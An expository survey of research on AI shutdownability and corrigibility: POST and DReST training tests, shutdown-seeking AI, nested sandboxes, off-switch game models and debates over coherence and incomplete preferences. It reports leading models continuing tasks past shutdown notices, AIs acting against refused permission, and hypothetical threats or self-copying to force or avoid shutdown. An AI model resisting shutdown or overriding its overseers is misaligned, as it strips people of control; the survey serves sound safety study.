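Three sets of control prompts tested whether the models had learned something simpler, such as never touching the shutdown time. Qwen usually changed the chances when doing so gave better scores, and was close to indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. But when changing them was worse in every respect, Qwen avoided it only weakly, whereas a competent agent would always avoid it. Llama was reluctant to change the chances even when doing so would have improved its scores for every length. It seems to have learned, in part, to leave shutdown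 alone. That might be safe, but it is a different rule from Neutrality and could make a model less useful.

### Would the property last?

Thornley expects POST to survive training better than a full set of human values, mainly because it is simple. Trainers can see how long a run lasted, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately, whereas it is often unclear whether an action counts as manipulating people. Cullen and colleagues note that nobody has yet compared how well POST and its alternatives carry over to unfamiliar situations.

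Later training could still undo the effect of DReST training. Developers usually train a model in several stages, and an ordinary reward that favours longer runs in one stage would teach the model to prefer them again. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* recommends adding the DReST discount to the tasks a company already uses and giving the agent clear ways to affect its running time, such as asking for more time. A company would probably have to do this throughout training, wherever the agent could affect how long it ran.

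An agent that plans ahead might also have a reason to change its own preferences. Some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it worse off. If so, the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Engineers would then have to train it to do that as well.

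Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to carry over to any systems that an agent builds. A neutral agent might create helpers to make more paperclips, and the helpers might resist shutdown. Thornley answers that the easiest way for an agent to create a helper is to copy itself, and a copy would also be neutral. To make a capable helper that was not neutral, the agent would probably have to train it, and would then face the problem of getting the helper to do what it wanted. People could also watch for this training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

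This reply is less convincing if other capable models are already available, because the agent could delegate work to one of them without training anything. That model might try to prolong its own operation even though the neutral agent would not.

### Does the model describe real AI systems?

Thorstad accepts that the First Theorem follows from its conditions, but doubts it shows that dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. In Thornley's model, nobody asks the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to.

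A shutdown request could change an agent's choice in two ways. First, the request is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent continues, so an agent that cares about the results may prefer to shut down. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between obeying and defying the request, even if everything afterwards is the same. This second kind of agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem does not apply to it.

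Thornley's argument about trained dislikes is a partial answer, since an agent's concern for people's wishes might also be too narrow or too weak. Thorstad responds that an agent can fail to do everything people want and still care enough about them not to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how badly training could go wrong. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case engineers fail both to align an agent and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. POST could be worth having even if this is unlikely, provided it has few drawbacks.

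Thorstad thinks neutrality makes an agent much less useful. In a gridworld where pressing the button lets the agent collect far more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time, and the loss grows without limit as the extra coins become more valuable. Thornley's theory predicts less random behaviour in the real world, where every running time has some chance of occurring, but the agent would still refuse to give up anything to run longer, however much it could achieve with the extra time. That refusal also makes the agent safe, and people could reduce the loss by extending its running time themselves when they want it to continue.

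The idealised conditions can also be tested. The behavioural definition avoids the question of whether a neural network has preferences, but Thornley still needs trained systems to satisfy ILPACS and Maximality. Thornley expects competent agents to do so because training would remove wasteful behaviour, such as spending resources to influence a choice that doesn't matter. The Qwen and Llama results give this some support, but both models are small by current standards, and they chose from a written list of options with every probability stated. An agent on a real task would have to notice that an action affected its shutdown and estimate the probabilities itself.

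### Whether current models allow shutdown

Tests on more capable models have had mixed results. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to shut down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued to further problems in 88–95% of cases. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

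Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when told how to comply. The models also stopped when told that the shutdown was permanent and that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased their resistance if they had been trying to preserve themselves. It seems more likely that they were trying to finish the task and gave that instruction priority over the shutdown.

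In these tests, models generally complied when the instruction was clear, but some did not when it conflicted with an unfinished task. The models date from 2025 and the task was harmless, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems or higher-stakes situations. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown test, which would let researchers check compliance on a much wider range of tasks.

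## Giving AI the goal of being shut down, and whether AI would let itself be switched off

Thornley tried to design an AI with no preference about how long it runs. Two shorter papers in the AI safety issue consider other ways to keep control of an AI. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI that wants to be shut down. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines the older idea of an AI that lets people decide because it is unsure what they want, and argues that it might not always do so.

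### An AI whose only goal is to shut down

Many safety researchers try to give AI goals that match people's own. Goldstein and Robinson instead suggest making an AI's own shutdown its only final goal, which is useless to people but harmless and easy to reach. People would block the shutdown until the AI had done what they asked.

For example, designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe and open it when the AI has completed enough tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it can open the safe itself, but it will use this skill to shut itself down rather than to harm anyone. Designers who worry about internet access could put the shutdown instructions on a website. Such an AI fails one of Thornley's conditions because it tries to bring about its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson accept this because they consider shutdown a safe outcome.

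They claim three advantages. The first is that the goal is easier to train. Nobody knows how to define human flourishing precisely, but designers could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold and reward the AI in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. The AI could still learn the wrong goal. If it came to value pressing the button, it might disconnect the button so it could keep pressing. If it learned to shut down as often as possible, it would have a reason to get itself switched on again.

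The second advantage is that an AI that has shut down cannot keep using resources to become surer that it has met its goal. By contrast, an AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips might make a million, be 99.999% sure of success, and still keep going to raise that probability.

An AI with the goal of being shut down might take drastic steps first. A reader of the 2023 draft, *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, suggested that such an AI could start a nuclear war so that nobody was left to restart it. Goldstein and Robinson discuss a similar case, in which an AI wants to disempower humanity in case its first attempt to shut down fails. They reply that people might stop such an attack, so just trying to shut down would be more reliable. This is a good answer if the AI only wants to shut down now, but a weaker one if it wants never to run again.

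The third advantage is that shutdown warns developers. If the AI gains a dangerous ability, it shuts itself down, so its developers discover the problem when the system is already off. This works only for abilities that the designers thought to connect to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it also fails if the AI has secretly learned some other goal and behaves well until its release.

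Giving an AI the goal of being shut down leaves people little control over its goals. The AI may resist attempts to change that goal, because a different one would make it less likely to shut down.

### Would it threaten people?

Soares and colleagues had rejected shutdown-seeking AI because it would manipulate people into switching it off. Readers of the draft on LessWrong thought it might kill thousands of people, since that could be the quickest way to get shut down.

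One reader compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, one to get money for a staple factory and the other to get itself shut down. The first has some reason not to make the threat, because people can respond by shutting it down, which it would rather avoid. Shutting down the second gives it what it wants. People also have more reason to give in to the second, because an AI that is off cannot continue the attack, whereas the first might take the money and carry on.

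Another reader answered that people should comply with any plausible threat and build a better AI next time. Complying would not help if the AI caused harm without threatening it first.

Goldstein and Robinson regard manipulation as a sign that designers chose the wrong obstacles. In their view, doing its task should be the easiest way for the AI to get shut down. If an AI built to draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself switched off, people can switch it off and change the next version so that misbehaving is less rewarding. A slow shutdown, for instance, would leave a misbehaving AI just short of its goal, with too little computing power to do anything about it. The draft also suggested "happy" and "sad" shutdowns, so that people could threaten a disobedient AI with the sad one, but the published paper leaves this out.

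This reply works if the AI's first misdeed is mild, but people cannot just learn from a massacre and try again. A slow shutdown will deter the AI only if it expects its operators to stick to that plan in an emergency, when they would have strong reason to turn it off at once. Goldstein and Robinson say a decisive objection would have to prove that effective obstacles are impossible. That seems too much to ask of critics, since people who deploy a dangerous system should normally have to show that its safeguards work.

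Their fallback is to use shutdown-seeking AI only during development and give the finished system a different goal. Customers would then face no threats from an AI trying to get itself switched off, but the released system would no longer shut itself down if it gained a dangerous ability. Goldstein also suggested in the comments on the draft that shutdown goals could be most useful during development.

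It is also unclear what such an AI would have to shut down. The commenter Gwern pointed out that a language model can run as many copies at once and help create modified versions of itself. Goldstein replied that for an agent that keeps its memories as text, shutdown could mean adding no more memories. Gwern objected that the agent could still act, for example by copying itself to other computers. A footnote in the published paper mentions a worse case, in which an AI regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure every copy is off.

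### A sandbox that is meant to be escaped

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea using two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, the inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button is between them. The AI's main goal is to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world. If it can't shut down this way, its second goal is to be helpful.

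For each dangerous ability, the designers provide an easier, harmless way to use it to leave the inner sandbox. For example, an AI needs to understand how people think to manipulate them, so the inner sandbox might open when the AI solves puzzles about what people believe. If the puzzles are easier than manipulation, the AI should reach the button before it can manipulate or threaten anyone effectively. This answers the threat objection more specifically than Goldstein and Robinson did.

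Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who use this method will never create a dangerous AI. It has four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a more powerful one.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AI.

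The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the exercise is useful because it lists them. The first requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability. The third could fail if earlier training taught the AI to complete all its objectives, because it might delay its shutdown to finish its other work. The fourth depends on people, and a company whose product kept shutting itself down would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stopped. Conitzer presents the method as one safeguard to combine with others.

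### The off-switch game

A shutdown-seeking AI shuts down whenever it can. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that leaves the decision to a human. The AI can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The AI wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure whether the action is good for them, while the human knows.

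To see why the AI would defer, suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. This example is not from any of these papers.

act: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1

switch off: 0

defer: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the AI is at all uncertain whether the action is good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good. This is because the human stops the action exactly when it would be bad.

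They also consider humans who make mistakes. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In the illustration, suppose the human judges wrongly with probability e, either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one:

defer: 0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−8) = 5 − 9e

Acting without asking is better once e exceeds 4/9, or about 44%, so this AI would defer to someone whose judgment was only slightly better than a coin toss. More generally, if B is the probability that the action is good multiplied by how good it would be, and H is the probability that it is bad multiplied by how bad it would be, an AI inclined to act will do so without asking when

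e > H ÷ (B + H)

Here B is 5 and H is 4. As the AI becomes more confident that the action is good, H shrinks and the AI tolerates fewer mistakes.

Designers can't solve this just by making the AI extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later showed what the AI would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. So researchers knew before Neth's work that an AI might not defer to an unreliable human. Neth separates the assumptions behind the original proof and argues that real AI systems may not satisfy them.

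### When the AI doubts the answer

One of these assumptions is that the AI has perfect access to the human's preferences. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats every value to her between −10 and 90 as equally likely. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 45, and a 10% chance that she wouldn't, with an average value of −5. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Rob then books only if she would like it.

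Asking is better by only half a point, so if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob should book without asking. Her answer might mislead him because he mishears it, or because she lies, deceives herself about what she wants, or hides her preferences for strategic reasons.

Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing what Alice thinks, as long as it can make its own decision afterwards. But if 2% of her answers are misleading, it will book the hotel even when she refuses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the value of deferring to the value of information. Neth shows that the two can differ, because an AI that receives information is still free to choose, while one that defers is committed to obeying.

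Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably mistaken, provided that Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the AI would defer anyway. If deference depends on the AI's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

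### When the AI would rather not know

Neth also argues that an AI might not value learning about people's preferences. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. Neth questions the proof's assumptions that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for changing probabilities in light of evidence.

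Some decision theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, give extra weight to the worst outcomes. People often weigh risk this way and might want AI to do the same, but an agent that does so sometimes prefers to avoid information.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, and the human's answer is wrong 15% of the time. The AI starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability. If it listens, it acts after a yes and stops after a no, so it has a 98.5% chance of avoiding the harm and a 76.5% chance of getting the benefit.

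act without listening: −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2

listen, then decide: −10 + 0.985² × 10 + 0.765² × 10 ≈ 5.6

In this example, a "no" would be mistaken about 61% of the time, but the AI would still stop because it gives so much weight to the remaining risk. Beforehand, it expects to lose more than it gains from this caution, so it prefers to act without hearing the answer. An agent that maximised expected utility would lose nothing by hearing the answer.

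The other assumption fails if the AI doubts its own reasoning. Exact conditionalization takes too much computation for complicated problems, so real systems can at best approximate it. An advanced AI would probably know this. Neth shows that if an agent gives any positive probability to updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility requires it to refuse free information.

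These arguments show that an AI uncertain about human preferences will not necessarily defer to people, but they do not show how often it would refuse. Neth answers that a single refusal could be catastrophic, and that there is no good reason to think refusals would be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

The calculation above gives some reason for optimism. An AI that sees a serious risk of great harm has a large H, so it will defer even to fairly unreliable people. This supports Thorstad's argument, which draws on the off-switch game, that a shutdown request is evidence of danger. The danger is an AI that is wrongly confident that its plan is safe and thinks the people objecting are confused. Thorstad mentions Neth's criticism but does not answer it.

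### Other ways to make an AI defer

An AI may also have reason not to defer to a perfectly rational human. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider an AI that knows things the human doesn't. In their example, the human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

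| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should agree only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. If it could tell the human which code it had, the human would choose correctly every time and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed. Surprisingly, letting it share only part of this can make it defer less.

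Later researchers have looked for other reasons for an AI to defer. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI learns from rewards when to ask and when to act alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closer to restoring the guarantee. Nayebi's AI has five values, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Deferring scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, and these scores are weighted so heavily that no gain on the task can make up the difference.

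If that weight were 20 in the earlier illustration, deferring would be worth 20 + 5 − 9e and acting would be worth −20 + 1, ignoring the other three values. The AI would defer even to someone who was always wrong. That makes it controllable but not necessarily beneficial, and Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that they switch the AI off whenever their information suggests they should.

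This does not refute Neth. Nayebi's AI defers because its designers made deference its top priority, not because it is unsure what people want. Training must also give the AI these values accurately. Nayebi proves that small errors in training lead to only a small chance of disobedience, but for a single decision the proof requires the errors to be small in every possible situation, including those that never came up in training. Thornley had the same doubt about training an AI to dislike interfering with its shutdown button.

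## Whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility

Thornley's design for AI that allows itself to be shut down works only if the AI keeps its incomplete preferences as it becomes more capable. Many writers on AI risk have thought that it would not, because they believed that an agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory will make choices that are bad by its own standards.

### The argument from exploitation

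The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2007 and 2008, claiming that a utility function could always represent an AI's preferences unless the AI had "vulnerabilities" that would make it lose resources for nothing in return. Yudkowsky then developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital that appeared on LessWrong in 2019. The essay compared the theorems behind expected utility to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

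One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least some situations.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI will therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility.

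Writers who accepted that advanced AI must maximise expected utility usually went on to argue that such an AI would gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The traveller who paid to get back a ticket to Amsterdam had intransitive preferences. An agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive is harder to exploit, though in 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a way to do it.

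In Thornley's version, A is a Fabergé egg and B is the agent's long-lost wedding album. A− is the egg less one dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with the egg and knows that it will receive two offers:

1. It can swap A for B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. It can then swap B for A−. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

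If it accepts both, it has the egg and one dollar less. An agent that considered the egg and the album exactly equal would refuse the second swap, because it would prefer the album to the egg less a dollar.

The agent's preferences allow this loss but do not require it. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that it ranks below one it turned down earlier. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will then refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It keeps the album, which it does not rank below the egg.

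Thornley argues that this rule never makes the agent choose an option it likes less. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B if B is worse than A, which forces a bad choice only if C is worse still. But then both options are worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A at the start. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

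The rule has other drawbacks. The agent must remember what it has turned down, and its choice between two options may depend on its history. The rule also needs an exception for luck. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing, and loses. If someone then offers it $49, the rule as first stated would make it refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. After a reader raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the rule to cases where the agent has not resolved any uncertainty since its earlier choice.

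The rule's most important drawback for AI safety is that it gradually fills gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent that has given up the egg for the album must from then on act as if it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley worked out that the gaps would stop affecting behaviour altogether only once the agent had, for every pair of options with a gap between them, turned down something better than one of the two. This might take a very long time, or never happen.

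The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule in 2019, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. This prevents the loss of the dollar but can also make the agent miss a gain. If an agent with the egg is offered the album for it, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent refuses the first swap and never gets the extra dollar.

### What the theorems prove

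Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, posted in February 2023, argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Writers on AI had cited several results as if they showed this.

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility exactly when its preferences meet the four axioms | Dominated strategies |
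| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another result of the same kind | Dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
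| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | Agents with incomplete or intransitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's 2007 paper. Omohundro overlooks completeness, so he treats an agent without preference cycles as if it could rank all its options.

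Money pumps could supply the missing argument for the axioms, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson had used them that way in a 2022 book, *Money-Pump Arguments*. But Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails.

### Objections on the forums

Thornley's post has 136 comments, according to LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, a list of posts on the subject. Many readers disliked the title. One compared it to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because those theorems have assumptions.

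Shah made this objection more precise in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. It concerns an agent that puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another. Suppose the agent can't be money-pumped, meaning that nobody can profit by taking it through a series of switches that ends where it began. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1.

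Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles. Shah pointed out that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. They eventually agreed that an agent with complete preferences must behave as an expected utility maximiser to avoid dominated strategies, but they still disagreed about whether anyone had been making a mistake. Shah, who had already criticised the argument in 2018, thought it unreasonable to expect every summary of a theorem to list its assumptions. But Thornley quotes fourteen papers and posts, most of which do not mention completeness, and completeness is the assumption that matters for agents designed to have gaps in their preferences.

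Yudkowsky thought the missing step was easy to supply, because if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. Thornley answered that the agent can refuse a swap without preferring what it already has. Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked what a powerful agent with gaps in its preferences would do. Such an agent would also have to avoid passing up free money, since that counts as domination too.

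The exchange on LessWrong ended without a worked example, but one can be built from what Thornley had written on the other forum. An agent might choose A over B, then accept B in exchange for A, which suggests that it prefers neither. If it is then offered A plus a dollar for B, it would accept if it considered A and B equal, but it may refuse if it has a preferential gap between them. An agent that refuses ends up with B, which it does not rank below anything it has turned down. This shows that an agent can violate the completeness axiom without following a dominated strategy, but not that powerful agents are likely to be like this.

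Other readers suggested how such gaps in an AI's preferences might arise. Ranking every pair of options might take too much computation, or the AI might learn incomplete preferences from people. Engineers might also train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, whatever the alternatives.

One critic argued that decision theory concerns only what an agent does, so an agent that follows Thornley's rule has complete preferences that it forms as it makes its choices. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it has wasted its money and may change its behaviour, but if it cares about making that sequence of trades, it has got what it wanted. Its behaviour alone does not show which it cares about, so anyone who predicts that it will change must first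 make an assumption about this.

Thornley conceded more on transitivity, allowing that there may be some reason to expect advanced AI's preferences to be transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a cent to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A, ending up with A but two cents poorer. An agent that foresaw the upgrades would take A at the start and lose nothing, but Thornley had become less sure that advanced AI would know its future trades.

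The reader who proposed this pump also found a strange result for agents that do look ahead. If taking A at the start costs a penny, the agent will pay it, because choosing C would lead to A at a cost of two pennies. If the upgrades are unavailable and A is free, the agent will sometimes choose C. The agent therefore pays to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but noted that the agent never ends up with something worse than another option it could have had.

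### Bales's three premises

When Thornley asked Bales for comments on the post, Bales replied with a draft paper on the same argument. Kirk-Giannini announced *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) on LessWrong as the first paper from the AI safety issue. The paper is about AI at least roughly as capable as people across scientific, economic, political and military work. Bales identifies three premises in the argument and rejects all of them.

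Bales denies that an agent can be exploited for violating continuity, although money-pump arguments have been given for all four axioms. An agent that violates continuity, as Barrington's constrained AI does, might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1% or 0.001%. This seems excessive, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so there is no guaranteed loss. Bales suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, or using a mathematical model that does without it.

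The **Avoidance** premise is that advanced AI will not be exploitable. The argument for it is that people and AI itself will put great effort into making AI competent, and market competition will add to the pressure. Bales replies that successful organisations are often exploitable. For example, if Alice and Bob on a company's three-member board prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, majority voting gives the board cyclic preferences. Companies in competitive markets still use majority voting. Boards are weak evidence about AI, though, because a board has to combine several people's preferences, and a single AI system may not.

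Bales's comparison of the advantages and disadvantages of satisfying the axioms is more convincing. To run a money pump, someone has to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. That person could also lie to the AI or threaten it, and satisfying the axioms would not protect it from either. Developers could put the same effort into improving the AI in other ways, such as its understanding of financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly also takes too much computation if the AI has a detailed model of the world.

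An AI that helps to train its successor may have a further reason to keep its inconsistencies. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for something worse.

Bales most firmly rejects the informativeness premise, that knowing an AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility helps to predict what it will do. He argues that expected utility theory can fit any behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences seem cyclic, but perhaps it values a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3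 more than a carrot at time 3. In that case, it has maximised its utility. Grace had made the related point that rationalising an agent's behaviour as coherent does not show that it is coherent.

The theory is informative only if we restrict what the AI might value. Researchers might justify a restriction by studying current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. But both approaches rely on claims about AI, and the argument was attractive because it seemed to need few such claims.

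Bales still thinks that the risk of exploitation will push AI towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations that it meets often and in which others are likely to exploit it. Bales recommends combining this model with others, including game theory and less formal ideas about goals.

Thornley and Bales both reject the argument, but they disagree about completeness. In a footnote, Bales says he suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is to predict an AI's behaviour, even though he had argued with Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, that decision theory should make room for such preferences.

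The disagreement matters less than it seems, because Bales asks what AI will be like by default, while Thornley asks what engineers could build. Ordinary training could push AI towards complete preferences even if engineers could train it to keep a few gaps in them, though Thornley needs those gaps to last.

### Gustafsson's defence of completeness

Gustafsson's book already contains a reply to Thornley's rule. Its defence of completeness starts from decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Under this principle, an agent that holds the album can ignore the whole egg, because it can no longer get it back, so swapping the album for the egg less a dollar cannot be irrational.

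Making both swaps is irrational, though, because the agent ends up worse off than it needed to be. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, so if the second swap is not irrational, the first must be. An agent with these preferences should therefore never give up the egg when doing so leads to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences force it into a loss.

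In the forum discussion, Gustafsson classed Thornley's rule as a form of resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to an earlier plan, and noted that the book had already criticised it. Gustafsson's main objection was that an agent holding the album has no reason to refuse the egg less a dollar, since the egg is gone. Gustafsson also argued that avoiding money pumps isn't enough of a reason to adopt the rule, because completing one's preferences would avoid them too.

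Thornley replied that Gustafsson was defending a claim about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. An AI could refuse the second swap simply because it is disposed to. Most people let past choices influence them, and an AI might remember its choices better than people do.

This answers Gustafsson's worry for engineering purposes, because engineers can train a disposition without showing that it is rationally required. But an AI that reflected on its own behaviour might still see no reason why options it can no longer have should matter, and stop following the rule.

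Another reader doubted the step that makes the first swap irrational. If the agent can refuse the second swap when it is offered, it seems to have no reason to avoid the situation. The reader suspected that Gustafsson's principle seems plausible only because people mistakenly treat a preferential gap as a tie, and even a tiny risk of a worse outcome could break a tie.

### Would the gaps close over time?

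Wentworth argued in 2019 that incomplete preferences were harmless, but he withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023). Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom pizza, or mushroom for anchovy. Such an agent works like a committee whose members want different things and can each veto a trade.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members could all do at least as well by making a contract. In the example of the egg and the album, the member who cares about the egg would veto the first swap and miss the extra dollar. A contract to make both swaps would prevent this loss, but the committee would then be willing to trade the egg for the album, as if it ranked the album higher. If the agent makes enough contracts like this, or changes its own preferences to the same effect, its preference gaps will close. An AI trained to have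 no preference about when it shuts down might acquire one this way.

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only agents that apply the veto without looking ahead. An agent that foresees ending up with the egg plus a dollar can make both swaps without any contract. Contracts may also take substantial resources to make, and members who hide information from each other may fail to agree on a deal that would benefit them both.

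Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned this reply into a set of proofs. Under its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. If the agent is offered the album and then the egg less a dollar, it may end up with the egg or the album, but never with the egg less a dollar. If the last offer is instead the egg plus a dollar, it will end up with that or the album.

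Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is never forced into a sure loss, never accepts one voluntarily and never passes up a sure gain. The result covers agents that replan at every step, agents that work backwards from their predicted later choices, and agents that stick to their first plan. It also holds under uncertainty, but for agents that replan at every step it holds only if an event's probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent's preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

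Petersen then considers whether the rule would lead to trammelling, where the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that an agent that knows what choices may lie ahead picks one acceptable plan arbitrarily and carries it out. For example, a mule that cannot rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water.

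Petersen proves that, in cases without chance events, no gaps close if the later choices involve only familiar options. Some gaps may close if the agent meets options it had not considered, but the number of options it cannot rank against each other limits how many can close. Some gaps therefore remain no matter how many choices the agent faces.

These proofs answer the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated strategies, but they are less reassuring about shutdown. Once the agent has picked a plan, it follows that plan as firmly as an agent with complete preferences would, so its behaviour depends heavily on which plans were acceptable at the start. If a gap in its preferences closes, that gap might be the one engineers needed for shutdown. The proofs also cover only agents that keep following Petersen's rule.

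### Whether trained models have coherent preferences

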